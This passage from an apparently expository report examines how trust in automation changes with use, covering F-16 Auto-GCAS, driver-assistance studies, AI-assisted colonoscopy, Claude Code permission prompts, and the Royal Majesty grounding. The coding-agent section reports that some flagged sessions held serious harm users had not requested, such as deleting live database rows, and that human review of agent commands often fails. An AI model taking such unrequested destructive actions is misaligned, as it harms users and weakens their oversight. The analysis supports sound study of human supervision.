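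A wrong activation is more dangerous than an ordinary false alarm because it moves the aircraft. A pilot making a low attack could lose the target, and a pilot flying close to another aircraft could hit it. The designers therefore ranked their requirements: first, do no harm; second, do not impede the pilot; third, avoid a collision.

The system's main purpose comes last because pilots can switch Auto-GCAS off, and if it kept interrupting them, it would soon protect very few of them. Niedober and colleagues report that nuisance warnings had already led pilots to turn off older ground-warning systems, and disabled warnings have also preceded accidents elsewhere.

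To find out when pilots would consider an automatic recovery a nuisance, the developers had them fly towards terrain and pull up when they reached their own comfort limit. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. From these flights the developers concluded that a recovery seems too early if it starts more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a hard pull-up would still clear the ground. The system also has to allow for errors in the map, the sensors and the predicted flight path within those 1.5 seconds.

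This limit rules out a system that only warns the pilot. Even an alert pilot needs at least two seconds to start a proper recovery reliably, so a warning early enough to help would be a nuisance because it would come at least half a second too early. An unconscious pilot couldn't respond at all. The designers solved both problems by automating the recovery.

### Test pilots before the system entered service

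Also in 2014, Koltai, Ho and colleagues reported on 15 experimental test pilots with a median of two and a half years' experience of Auto-GCAS (*Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*). They used questionnaires and interviews, and observed the pilots at work, at conferences and over meals.

Eleven of the pilots marked their initial and current trust on a graph, where a diagonal line showed trust that matched the system's capability. Most marked their initial trust well below the line and their current trust just below it. The pilots described this remaining doubt as healthy scepticism, which they had learned in training.

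The graph is weaker evidence than it looks because the pilots marked both points in hindsight, and those who now liked the system may have exaggerated their early doubts. The pilots also judged the system's capability themselves, so a pilot who overestimated it and trusted the system accordingly would still have marked a point on the line.

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, found that the lack of false alarms did most to build the test pilots' trust. The pilots also trusted the system because they had seen it work reliably in tests and because it pulled up much as they would have. The display helped too, because two arrowheads moved closer together as a pull-up approached, so it didn't surprise the pilots.

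Pilots told Koltai and colleagues that their good opinion of the engineers and managers behind the system had raised their trust in it before they flew with it. The pilots were also more likely to trust a new technology if a fellow pilot presented it than if an engineer or manager did.

Rumours had the opposite effect. After one crash, people said that Auto-GCAS didn't work, although the aircraft didn't have it. Some pilots believed they had flown with Auto-GCAS when they had used a different system with a similar name.

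Most of the test pilots accepted Auto-GCAS, which takes control and reports afterwards what it did. Several, however, said it would be useful for their colleagues but they would not need it themselves. Some decision makers also believed that good pilots don't crash. A pilot can therefore think highly of the system and still see little reason to keep it switched on.

Trust in the system also has at least two parts. When researchers asked the engineers to estimate the pilots' trust, one engineer marked two points, one for trust that the system would save the aircraft and another for trust that it would not interfere with the mission. A pilot who switches it off before a low attack may trust it completely to prevent a crash but suspect that it will interfere with the attack.

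### Operational pilots after 2014

Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that test pilots who helped develop a system may be biased in its favour. The Air Force therefore planned a four-year study of operational pilots. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) describes it as an attempt to record the pilots' experiences and concerns as they emerged.

Opinion seems to have changed quickly. AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot* quotes Mark Skoog, a NASA engineer who worked on the system, as describing a "complete reversal in pilot opinion" within weeks of its introduction. He is not a neutral observer, but stories of early saves could explain a rapid change. Air Force Magazine reports that the system saved two pilots in its first four months, one of them during a steep strafing attack.

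Researchers also surveyed 142 operational fighter pilots online. The pilots' trust was related to their personal characteristics, what they had learned about the system, and the situation, which roughly matches the three layers that Hoff and Bashir describe. Only about 12% (roughly 17 pilots) had ever experienced an activation.

For the other 88%, every flight without an unwanted fly-up was evidence that Auto-GCAS would not interfere. They had no first-hand evidence that it would save them, so they had to rely on briefings, test results and other pilots' stories. The same would be true of any safety system that acts only in rare emergencies.

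*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) covers the first year of interviews with F-16 pilots. The pilots generally liked the system, and the researchers judged their trust to be appropriate. Knowing that the system had saved lives raised the pilots' trust, while healthy scepticism limited it. The researchers were surprised to hear that activations did not harm reputation, because a fly-up could easily have embarrassed a pilot in a culture where good pilots don't crash, and unwanted fly-ups could have damaged the system's reputation.

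When the system had faults, pilots blamed the hardware. This can protect trust in the design, because a technician can replace a broken part and the pilot has no reason to doubt the system on other aircraft. Pilots may often be right about the cause. But a failed sensor leaves a pilot as unprotected as faulty software does, so a hardware fault should still lower trust in that aircraft until someone repairs it. If pilots blamed hardware out of habit, they might also be slow to notice a software flaw.

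Stories of saves are also an incomplete record, because only pilots who survive can describe what happened and show colleagues the video. Accident investigators can fill part of this gap by reporting whether Auto-GCAS was installed, switched on and working. Those reports would also help correct rumours like the one about the crashed aircraft that didn't have the system.

### The safety record and what it leaves out

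According to Air Combat Command, the part of the Air Force responsible for its combat aircraft, the development flights included 1,670 automatic fly-ups without a failure. If those fly-ups were independent and representative, the true failure rate was probably below 0.2%. The designers expected the system to prevent up to 98% of the ground collisions in the historical record. That estimate is lower than the success rate in testing because it also allows for accidents that the system can't prevent.

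By July 2021, the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) credited the system with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, most recently in July 2020. *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved.

Edwards AFB's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports that, before the system entered service, officials predicted it would save 14 F-16s and 10 people over the rest of the F-16's life. The number of pilots saved passed 10 in less than six years. The comparison isn't exact, because the forecast seems to assume that some pilots would have survived a crash, whereas the official count includes everyone on board.

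The number of saves also can't show how much safer flying has become, because it depends on how often pilots get into danger. A simple formula separates the two:

crashes = L × g × (1 − s × e)

L is the number of ground collisions that would have happened without the system, and g is how many times more often pilots get into danger because they have it. The system is on in a share s of those dangerous moments and prevents a share e of the collisions when it is on. The table uses an invented period with L = 10 and sets e at 98%.

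| Situation | Saves | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| No system | 0 | 10 |
| Always on, pilots fly as before | 9.8 | 0.2 |
| Off in 10% of dangerous moments | 8.8 | 1.2 |
| Always on, twice as many dangerous moments | 19.6 | 0.4 |

Switching the system off in a tenth of dangerous moments makes crashes about six times as common. Less careful flying only doubles the number of crashes here, but it also doubles the number of saves, so a growing list of saves could mean that pilots are taking more risks.

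With Auto-GCAS always on, pilots would have to get into danger 50 times as often as before to cancel out its benefit. That is very unlikely, but the calculation assumes that the system would still prevent 98% of collisions. This figure comes from accidents involving pilots who flew without it, and pilots who use it as a combat tool could get into situations that those accidents don't represent. If it prevented only 90% of collisions, a tenfold increase in dangerous situations would cancel out the benefit.

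Some evidence of less careful flying comes from pilots' own accounts, and there is no other evidence of it. Three of the 15 test pilots told Koltai and colleagues that having the system would change how they flew, and one said he had flown lower and felt more comfortable doing so. Ho and colleagues found only that the display cue had the potential to change how operational pilots fly. Neither finding shows how common the change is or whether it has caused a crash.

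The chevrons are part of the problem because, although they help pilots anticipate a fly-up and recover on their own first, a pilot could also use them to judge how low it is possible to fly. Pilots who tested the system during development generally wanted the chevrons off by default, while those who tested it for operational use wanted them on. Koltai and colleagues suggested a simulator experiment to compare how low pilots fly with and without them.

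Lyons and colleagues report that pilots can switch the system off, but not how often they do. Edwards AFB describes one squadron whose pre-flight checklist requires pilots to make sure that Auto-GCAS is on. This should make pilots less likely to leave it off by mistake, but it wouldn't stop one from deliberately turning it off later. The pilot studies include self-reports of less careful flying but don't measure how often pilots switch the system off, although switching it off has the larger effect in the example.

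### Drivers learning to use adaptive cruise control

Few F-16 pilots experience an activation, but drivers use adaptive cruise control for minutes or hours at a time. It keeps a set speed and slows the car to maintain a gap from the vehicle ahead. Drivers must still watch the road, because the system can't handle every situation.

In 2013, Beggiato and Krems gave drivers different descriptions of the same cruise control, then had them use it repeatedly in a simulator. Trust grew among drivers who were correctly told its limits. Drivers whose description left out its problems lost trust as they drove and did not regain it during the study. The system behaved the same way for both groups, so the difference came from their expectations.

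This supports a suggestion from the short experiments that an error lowers trust less if people know about it in advance. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) found that system malfunctions in simulator drives lowered trust, but that it recovered quickly as people kept using the automation. Beggiato and Krems's results suggest that recovery is harder when drivers keep discovering problems that nobody told them about.

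In a second study, Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues asked 15 people who had never used adaptive cruise control (ACC) to drive a test car with it ten times on real roads (*Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, 2015). Trust rose quickly at first and levelled off after about five drives. That pattern fits models in which each new experience changes trust less than the one before.

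The drivers had learned about the system's limits at the start, but limits they didn't encounter tended to drop out of their understanding of how the system worked. An early warning may therefore protect trust during the first weeks but be of little use when the problem first occurs a year later. In Ruth's control room, staff might have forgotten a single training session about slow leaks long before the model missed one. An employer could repeat the warning from time to time or let people practise with the failure in a simulator.

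Neither study shows whether drivers watched the road less as their trust grew. That would require recordings of where they looked, which researchers have since collected in other studies.

### Repeated use of AI advice

*The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, a December 2025 doctoral dissertation from Eindhoven, covers several timescales. In three experiments, people made a series of legal decisions with advice from AI. In a fourth, participants planned deliveries in four sessions over two weeks while the AI system's performance changed. The last study consisted of interviews with logistics professionals who had used an AI planning tool for several years.

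Trust and reliance were related but developed differently over time. People did not always adjust well when the system's performance changed. Some early experiences continued to influence their behavior, so for a while they relied on the system too much or too little. An assessor predicting how people will respond to an update may therefore need to know how the system performed when those people first used it.

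As Guo and Yang's model would predict, people tolerated a system's errors better once they were more familiar with it. This tolerance is helpful if an experienced planner recognises a harmless error and corrects it, but dangerous if errors have become more frequent and the planner treats them as normal. The dissertation therefore warns that it may not always be appropriate for trust to recover.

Besides the system's performance, social and ethical considerations and the task itself also affected how trust and reliance developed. For example, a planner may reject a good route because it would be unfair to a driver. In a usage log that rates routes only by cost, this would appear as a needless override, even though the planner did not doubt the system's calculations.

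### Drop-out, self-report and missing comparison groups

Workplace studies can reveal influences that nobody thought to include in an experiment. A laboratory study of Auto-GCAS, for example, would probably not have examined the effect of rumours about an aircraft that didn't carry it, or whether an activation affects reputation.

Workplace studies are harder to interpret, partly because people leave. Suppose ten planners start using a tool, six with a trust score of 0.8 and four with a score of 0.4, for an average of 0.64. If the four doubters change jobs, the average rises to 0.80 although nobody's trust has changed. Interviews with long-term users have a similar problem because they miss anyone who gave up on the system early. Researchers can reduce this bias by comparing each person's answers only with their own earlier ones and by contacting people who stop using the system.

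Self-reports are especially unreliable when the behaviour breaks the rules or reflects badly on the person. A pilot may not want to tell an interviewer that he flies closer to the ground because he expects a computer to save him. He may also not have noticed a gradual change in his flying. Flight recordings could show both the low flying and the gradual change, and researchers could compare them with the interviews to see whether pilots who report more trust fly lower.

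Without a comparison group, the cause of a change in trust is uncertain. Pilots who trust Auto-GCAS more after a year may do so because it performed well, but they have also gained flying experience and received more training. Beggiato and Krems avoided this problem by giving different groups different information. The on-road study had no such groups, so it can show how trust developed but not how much of the change came from using the system.

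Some F-16s received Auto-GCAS before others, so researchers could have compared aircraft with and without it. They would have had to allow for differences between the aircraft and their missions, because the first F-16s to receive the system were newer models with compatible digital computers. The US Navy will begin installing it on its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. If researchers start recording how low pilots fly before the first installation, they could compare squadrons that have the system with squadrons still waiting for it, and count how often pilots turn it off.

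## Recorded behaviour of drivers, doctors and programmers

Flight recordings could show low flying that pilots don't mention in interviews. Cameras in cars, hospital records and software logs already provide this kind of evidence about other automated systems. They show what people do in real use, including habits that people hide or haven't noticed, but not why they do it. A driver who picks up a phone may trust the car or may be bored, so anyone using these records to study trust has to rule out other explanations.

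### A month with partial driving automation

Partial driving automation keeps a car in its lane and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by car insurers, worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to film people who borrowed such cars for a month. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) covers 29 drivers from the Boston area who used a Volvo S90 as if it were their own. Drivers are supposed to keep their hands on the wheel when using the car's Pilot Assist system. Reagan and colleagues compared the first two weeks with the last two, counting only highway driving above 25 mph.

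Volvo changed the software twice during the study, so Reagan and colleagues split the drivers into three groups. Group A drove before either update, group B after the first, which kept the automatic steering engaged on more stretches of road, and group C after the second, which made the hands-on-wheel warnings more urgent. In the table, "distracted" means handling a phone, the car's controls or another object, or eating, drinking or grooming. Each cell gives the value for the first half of the month, then the value for the second half.

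| Group | Hours with Pilot Assist | Time distracted with Pilot Assist | Time distracted in manual driving | Both hands off with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 1.6, then 1.0 | 5.7%, then 18.8% | 12.1%, then 16.8% | 0.5%, then 6.2% |
| B (10 drivers) | 2.4, then 0.6 | 7.4%, then 24.7% | 12.8%, then 9.6% | 0.1%, then 0.0% |
| C (9 drivers) | 18.0, then 7.9 | 31.8%, then 33.7% | 15.2%, then 18.7% | 1.5%, then 2.0% |

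Drivers in groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it at first, and more distracted with it later. Drivers who started out wary of the system and came to trust it would behave this way. Trust in Pilot Assist can't explain why group A also became more distracted in manual driving, perhaps because they were getting used to the car or the cameras. But their distraction rose by 13 percentage points with Pilot Assist and by only 5 without it.

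These percentages come from very little driving. Group A had both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of one hour in the second half, or about four minutes in total for ten people. Group B's 24.7% amounts to about nine minutes, nearly all spent on eating, grooming and similar activities, so a few meals eaten while driving could account for much of the increase.

IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) covers an earlier analysis of the ten drivers in group A. After correcting errors in the video coding, IIHS stated that these drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month as at the beginning. In the later paper, however, 17 is the ratio of the odds with Pilot Assist to the odds in manual driving during the second half of the month, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 88. The ratio between the two halves of the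 month is about 10. Group B's drivers hardly ever took both hands off the wheel.

Group C provides most of the data and shows no clear growth in distraction with Pilot Assist, because its drivers were distracted about a third of the time from the start. Their training may have contributed. Researchers taught groups A and B mostly how to use the system and what its limits were, but they emphasised its benefits to group C and demonstrated it on the road. Beggiato and Krems had found that drivers who were told nothing about a system's problems started with more trust than its performance could sustain. Other differences could also matter. Group C had newer software, IIHS had recruited its drivers because they drove more highway miles, and they were somewhat more distracted in manual driving too. Reagan said the team couldn't be sure the software changes were responsible.

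IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that all three groups in the trial were distracted more often with Pilot Assist than without it. Over the whole month, the raw percentages support this only for group C. Group A was distracted for about 11% of its time with Pilot Assist and 14% when driving manually, and group B for about 11% and 12%. In the second half of the month, the claim does hold for all three groups.

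How much people use a system also affects total risk. The 29 drivers used Pilot Assist for about 28% of their highway time in the first half and 16% in the second. As a result, drivers in group C went from spending about 14% of all their highway time distracted with Pilot Assist on to 8%, even though they became slightly more distracted while using it. An assessor who looked only at behaviour during assisted driving would miss this fall.

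### Learning how to satisfy a reminder

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2025) studied 14 people who drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month and had never used partial automation before. At the time, Tesla's Autopilot monitored the driver's attention only through a sensor that detected turning force on the steering wheel. If the sensor detected nothing for a short time, the car displayed a reminder. If the driver didn't respond, the warnings became more urgent, and eventually the car slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

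The drivers covered a little more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. Between the first and fourth weeks, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while escalated warnings fell by 64%. The video showed that drivers had become less attentive, although the fall in escalated warnings alone might suggest the opposite. Around the time of the reminders, they increasingly looked away, took both hands off the wheel and did other things, and they took their hands off again sooner once a reminder stopped.

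The drivers had learned that a nudge of the wheel would end the reminder. Some may have trusted Autopilot's driving no more than before and simply become better at dealing with its reminders. About half of the warnings came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel, which could also have taught drivers that a warning seldom meant anything.

With only 14 drivers, one person can have a large effect on the totals. Only 72 warnings escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout, 12 of them for the same driver. If that driver learned to respond in time during the month, that alone could explain much of the 64% fall. A fleet manager should also be careful with such a statistic because drivers can improve it without watching the road any more closely.

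### Looking away and taking over

Where drivers look matters more for safety than whether they hold the wheel. *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention* used video of people driving on the interstate with Autopilot. When the automation was on, their longest glances away from the road were longer, and they looked away for more total time during a run of glances. The study compared driving with and without automation, so it doesn't show whether glances lengthened as drivers gained experience.

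The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* found that after six to eight weeks of driving with automation, people paid less attention to driving when the automation was on, at least on simple roads. Physiological measures of their workload didn't show the same pattern.

The type of road matters for estimating how many failures drivers will miss. Suppose drivers miss every failure that happens while they are distracted and catch all the others. If failures come at random moments, group A's chance of missing one would have risen from about 6% to 19% over the month. But if drivers look away mostly on straight, empty roads, and the automation fails mostly at road works or faded lane markings, the rise would be smaller. The video percentages don't show which is the case, because they don't include whether drivers noticed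 particular failures.

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) examines the moment when a driver takes control. "Longitudinal" in the title refers to motion along the road, not change over months. The dataset contains 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers, with video and vehicle data for the ten seconds before and after each one. Wang and Zhou excluded planned manoeuvres such as turns and analysed 6,206 takeovers in which the driver was staying in a lane or following another car.

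In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the automation switched off. The danger often kept growing briefly after the switch-off. Wang and Zhou studied 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of them, the shortest time to a collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to a collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

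A car closing on another keeps closing until its brakes take effect, so the gap will always narrow somewhat. The measurements therefore don't show that handing over control caused the narrowing. They do suggest why reacting slightly later can matter, because the driver still needs time to brake after noticing the problem.

A collection of takeovers also leaves out the drivers who should have taken over and didn't, so it can't provide a missed-failure probability. Its drivers don't represent everyone who buys a car with partial automation, since many contributed their own recordings through openpilot, a driving-assistance system that enthusiasts add to their cars.

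The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) describes a plan to examine distraction and drowsiness among more than 230 drivers, each of whom researchers observed for up to 18 months. Because the study includes crashes and near crashes, it could help connect inattention to harm. Month-long studies with borrowed cars show little about that connection, although investigators have found inattention in fatal crashes involving partial automation. In WTOP News' *New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete safety data still years out* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey says he thinks partial automation can have a safety benefit but worries that it may encourage distraction.

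### Detecting growths without AI after using it

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. An AI system can mark suspicious tissue on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors found adenomas without the AI once they had become used to having it.

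Four Polish centres introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had AI support. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795). Afterwards, when working without AI, they found one in 22.4% (145 of 648). The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after adjustment for patients' age and sex. If the patients were otherwise comparable, doctors missed an adenoma in about six more patients per hundred.

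In the examinations that Budzyń and colleagues compared, the AI system was off and the doctor knew it, so there was no advice to rely on and the result doesn't directly show over-trust. Trust might have contributed earlier. A doctor who expects the system to mark a growth may search less actively while it is on, then keep that habit or have less skill when it is off. The harm would then appear when the system is unavailable, and an assessor who measured only how often the system missed adenomas would not detect it.

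Loss of skill and a change of habit would call for different remedies. Doctors who had lost the ability to recognise a flat adenoma might need training and months of practice, while doctors who were waiting for the AI to mark one might return to normal after a few days without it. Three months seems a short time for specialists who have done thousands of examinations to lose much perceptual skill, so a change in how they searched is more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues didn't test recognition separately from searching, for example by asking the doctors to find adenomas in the same recorded examinations before and after they began using AI.

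Because the study is observational, it also cannot rule out causes unrelated to AI, such as changes in the patients or working conditions between the two periods. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, counting those done with and without it. Busier doctors might find fewer adenomas because they are tired or hurried.

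The examinations with AI make this objection stronger. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them (186 of 734), slightly below the 28.4% rate before they had AI. Randomised trials have generally found that this kind of AI raises detection. The doctors' own performance may have fallen so far that the AI couldn't make up for it, or something else, such as workload or a different mix of patients, may have reduced detection in every examination. The difference between the two rates could also be chance.

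The fall in unaided detection is a good reason to test doctors without AI from time to time, but it is weak evidence about their trust. In a stronger study, centres would start using AI at different times, and researchers would follow the same doctors throughout. If unaided detection fell at each centre only after it started using AI, workload would be a less likely explanation.

### Automatic approval and interruption in a coding agent

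Like drivers, programmers who work with a coding agent can supervise each action or let the system continue and step in when needed. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, writes software and can run commands on the user's computer. It can ask for permission before an action, or the user can let it approve actions automatically.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports usage data showing that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rose to more than 40% by about 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. The paper counts interruptions per turn, which is the work the agent does after a user's message until it stops. People with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users.

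These figures could reflect a decline in care. People who have seen the agent succeed hundreds of times may stop reading its commands, just as Ruth stopped checking the pressure curves. If so, a few more interruptions don't make up for giving up thousands of individual approvals.

Anthropic instead describes a change in how users supervise the agent. New users can reject an action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. Overall supervision could then stay as good, or improve if users spend less time on trivial commands and more on the direction of the work.

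Anthropic's interpretation predicts the rise in interruptions, but the rise doesn't rule out a decline in care, because longer turns give users more opportunities to interrupt. In a hypothetical example, a new user's turns contain 10 actions each and an experienced user's contain 30. If they interrupt 5% and 9% of turns respectively, that is about 0.5 and 0.3 interruptions per 100 actions. The experienced user therefore interrupts less often per action, despite interrupting a larger share of turns.

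People also interrupt for reasons unrelated to safety, such as changing their minds about the colour of a button. To see whether supervision has got better or worse, researchers would need to know how many harmful actions the agent attempted, how many the user stopped, and when. Timing matters because a user has time to interrupt a bad design that takes ten minutes to write, but can stop a command that deletes a database in under a second only by refusing it beforehand.

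### Dangerous commands among routine prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This fits a pattern often called approval fatigue, in which people who face many requests begin to accept them without reading them.

A high approval rate isn't enough to show carelessness. If only 2 commands in 1,000 were dangerous, a user who judged every command perfectly would approve 99.8% of them. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex. An experiment provides stronger evidence of this.

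A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. It never ran, even when a tester approved it.

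Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts. The later figure is close to the 3% of all permission prompts that ordinary users reject. The comparison is rough because the two groups did different work, but it suggests that people who had seen many prompts could hardly tell a dangerous command from a routine one, or no longer tried to.

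Most of the problem in this experiment was that review worked badly from the beginning. The missed-failure probability in the risk formula was already about 83% early in the session and rose to about 95%. The share of dangerous commands that people caught fell by more than two-thirds, but the share that got through rose by only about a seventh. Omar, the invented pharmacist, caught 80% of errors at first, so his missed-failure probability could rise much more.

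If experienced users in the February data had been stopping only about 14% of dangerous commands at the prompts, they gave up little protection by switching to automatic approval. If nobody watches automatically approved sessions, every dangerous command in them would get through, compared with 86.4% when the user approves each step. Raising the automatic share from 20% to 40% would then increase the overall share of dangerous commands that get through from about 89% to 92%. Any useful watching and interrupting could make up the difference. The number of commands the agent runs would probably affect the total risk far more.

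That calculation assumes the testers' detection rate is typical of users at work, which may be too pessimistic. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no projects of their own to lose. A programmer whose company's database is at stake might read more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, and they were not in the middle of an urgent repair.

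In real work, people sometimes fail to stop an automated system's harmful actions. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those that went through manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. The figure doesn't measure how common such harm is overall, because ordinary sessions were much less likely to be flagged.

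Users also prevent prompts from appearing. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and some of these rules were broad enough to permit almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. Pilots did much the same with older ground-warning systems that gave too many nuisance warnings. A user who writes a rule to skip prompts may trust the agent, or may distrust it a little but find the repeated prompts unbearable.

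### Trust, fatigue and other explanations

The drop from 17% to 5% could reflect growing trust, since testers saw dozens of harmless commands before the dangerous one. It could equally come from tiredness or a habit of pressing the same key. An hour's break would help separate these explanations, because tired people should catch dangerous commands more often after resting, whereas people who have learned to trust the agent should still trust it when they come back.

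Comparing early and late prompts is also a problem because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, and they may be the ones who would have missed the command wherever it appeared. Unless the vendor placed the command at random and nearly everyone stayed long enough to reach the later positions, some of the decline may be due to differences in who reached them. A follow-up could show each person one dangerous command early and another late, though the first might make them more alert to the second.

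Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3% of permission prompts. This suggests that general trust in the agent doesn't fully explain why they approve nearly all prompts, since users who simply trusted it would presumably reject few plans too. Plans may be easier to understand than a line of shell code, and they come up less often. But the gap doesn't only reflect how carefully users review, because they also reject sound plans that don't match what they want.

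Only people who keep using the agent reach a 750th session, so drop-out can distort the February comparison of new and experienced users, as it can distort interviews with long-term users. Suppose that 25 of 100 new users approve everything automatically in half of their sessions and the other 75 do so in a tenth of theirs, for an average of 20%. If all 25 of the first group stay but only 8 of the second, the average rises to about 40%, even though nobody has changed their behaviour.

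The interruption data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, about five months before the report. If the same is true of the approval data, a user who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Such heavy users probably differ from people who try the agent on a weekend. Anthropic can link each user's sessions, so it could check for this by tracking individual users from their first session to their 750th.

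The product changed during the same months, so a person's 750th session often used a better model and different settings than their tenth. Users may approve more because the agent makes fewer mistakes, in which case their trust could be well calibrated. The user population changed too. Anthropic reports elsewhere that the share of GitHub projects using coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, so someone who started in autumn may not resemble someone who started in spring. Comparing people who had the same number of sessions in different months would help separate the effects of experience from those of product improvements. Changes to the default settings need separate treatment, because they can move a user from manual to automatic approval without the user making any decision about trust.

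Anthropic also had a commercial interest in both sets of figures. In February, its account of skilled supervision supported giving agents more freedom. In August, it published the poor results of human review when it announced that an automated check would replace most permission prompts by default. Both accounts can be true, since people may review single commands badly and still be good at noticing when a long piece of work goes wrong. The sample of 1,053 testers is also much larger than the samples of 29 Volvo drivers and 14 Tesla drivers. But Anthropic commissioned the test and chose what to compare. No test has yet measured how many harmful actions an experienced user stops by watching and interrupting.

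## Accidents in which trust no longer matched the system

Experiments and usage records mostly show people missing failures that do little harm. Accident investigators start from the harm and work back to the failures and the missed checks. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents and publishes a probable cause for each, often with contributing factors. Its investigators can usually establish what the equipment and the people did, but they have to infer what people trusted, mostly from interviews after the accident and from checks that nobody made.

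### The Royal Majesty drifts off course

In June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. Its autopilot followed a planned route using positions from a GPS receiver. The events in this timeline come from the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

| Time | Ship and equipment | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| June 9, 12:52 pm | The GPS antenna cable works loose. The receiver chirps for one second, shows "SOL" and "DR" in small letters, and starts estimating the position from speed and heading. | Nobody notices. |
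| Until the next evening | The screen shows the ship on its route while wind and sea push it west. | They plot the position every hour, using GPS. |
| June 10, 6:45 pm | Radar shows an object where the first buoy of the Boston traffic lanes should be. It is probably a different buoy, well to the west. | The chief officer can't see it because of glare, and assumes it is the right one. |
| From 8:30 pm | Lookouts report a yellow light, then red lights that ships in the lanes don't normally see. | The second officer acknowledges the reports but does nothing more. |
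| 9:45 pm | The ship should have passed the second buoy. | The second officer hasn't seen it, but tells the master that he has. |
| After 10:10 pm | A lookout reports blue and white water ahead. | The second officer again does nothing. |
| 10:25 pm | The ship runs aground near Nantucket, 17 nautical miles from its displayed position. | |

Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The ship had drifted by an average of only half a mile an hour, so the crew had plenty of time to find the error.

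The officers had reason to expect a more obvious warning. When GPS had failed on this ship before, usually for a few minutes at a time, the map on the radar screen had jumped about and an autopilot alarm had sounded. The alarm went off when the GPS position was more than 200 metres from the position that the autopilot calculated from the ship's speed and heading. But once the receiver lost the satellites, it also calculated its position from speed and heading, using data from the same instruments. The two positions agreed almost exactly, so the alarm stayed silent although both were wrong.

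The officers therefore knew that GPS could fail, but they seem to have trusted the alarm to sound when it did. The NTSB thinks they probably didn't know about this weakness in the alarm, but that they were still wrong to rely on it alone.

The officers plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, but this couldn't reveal the error because they copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver. Their receiver for Loran-C, a navigation system that uses radio stations on land, showed the correct position when the ship ran aground. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers at 5 pm and 6 pm and found them about a mile apart. By then the ship was probably more than ten miles off course. The NTSB found no sign of a Loran-C fault and concluded that the officers weren't deliberately cross-checking. An automatic log on the bridge also showed that something was wrong, because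 it kept recording courses of 197° and 0° while the ship was steering about 336°.

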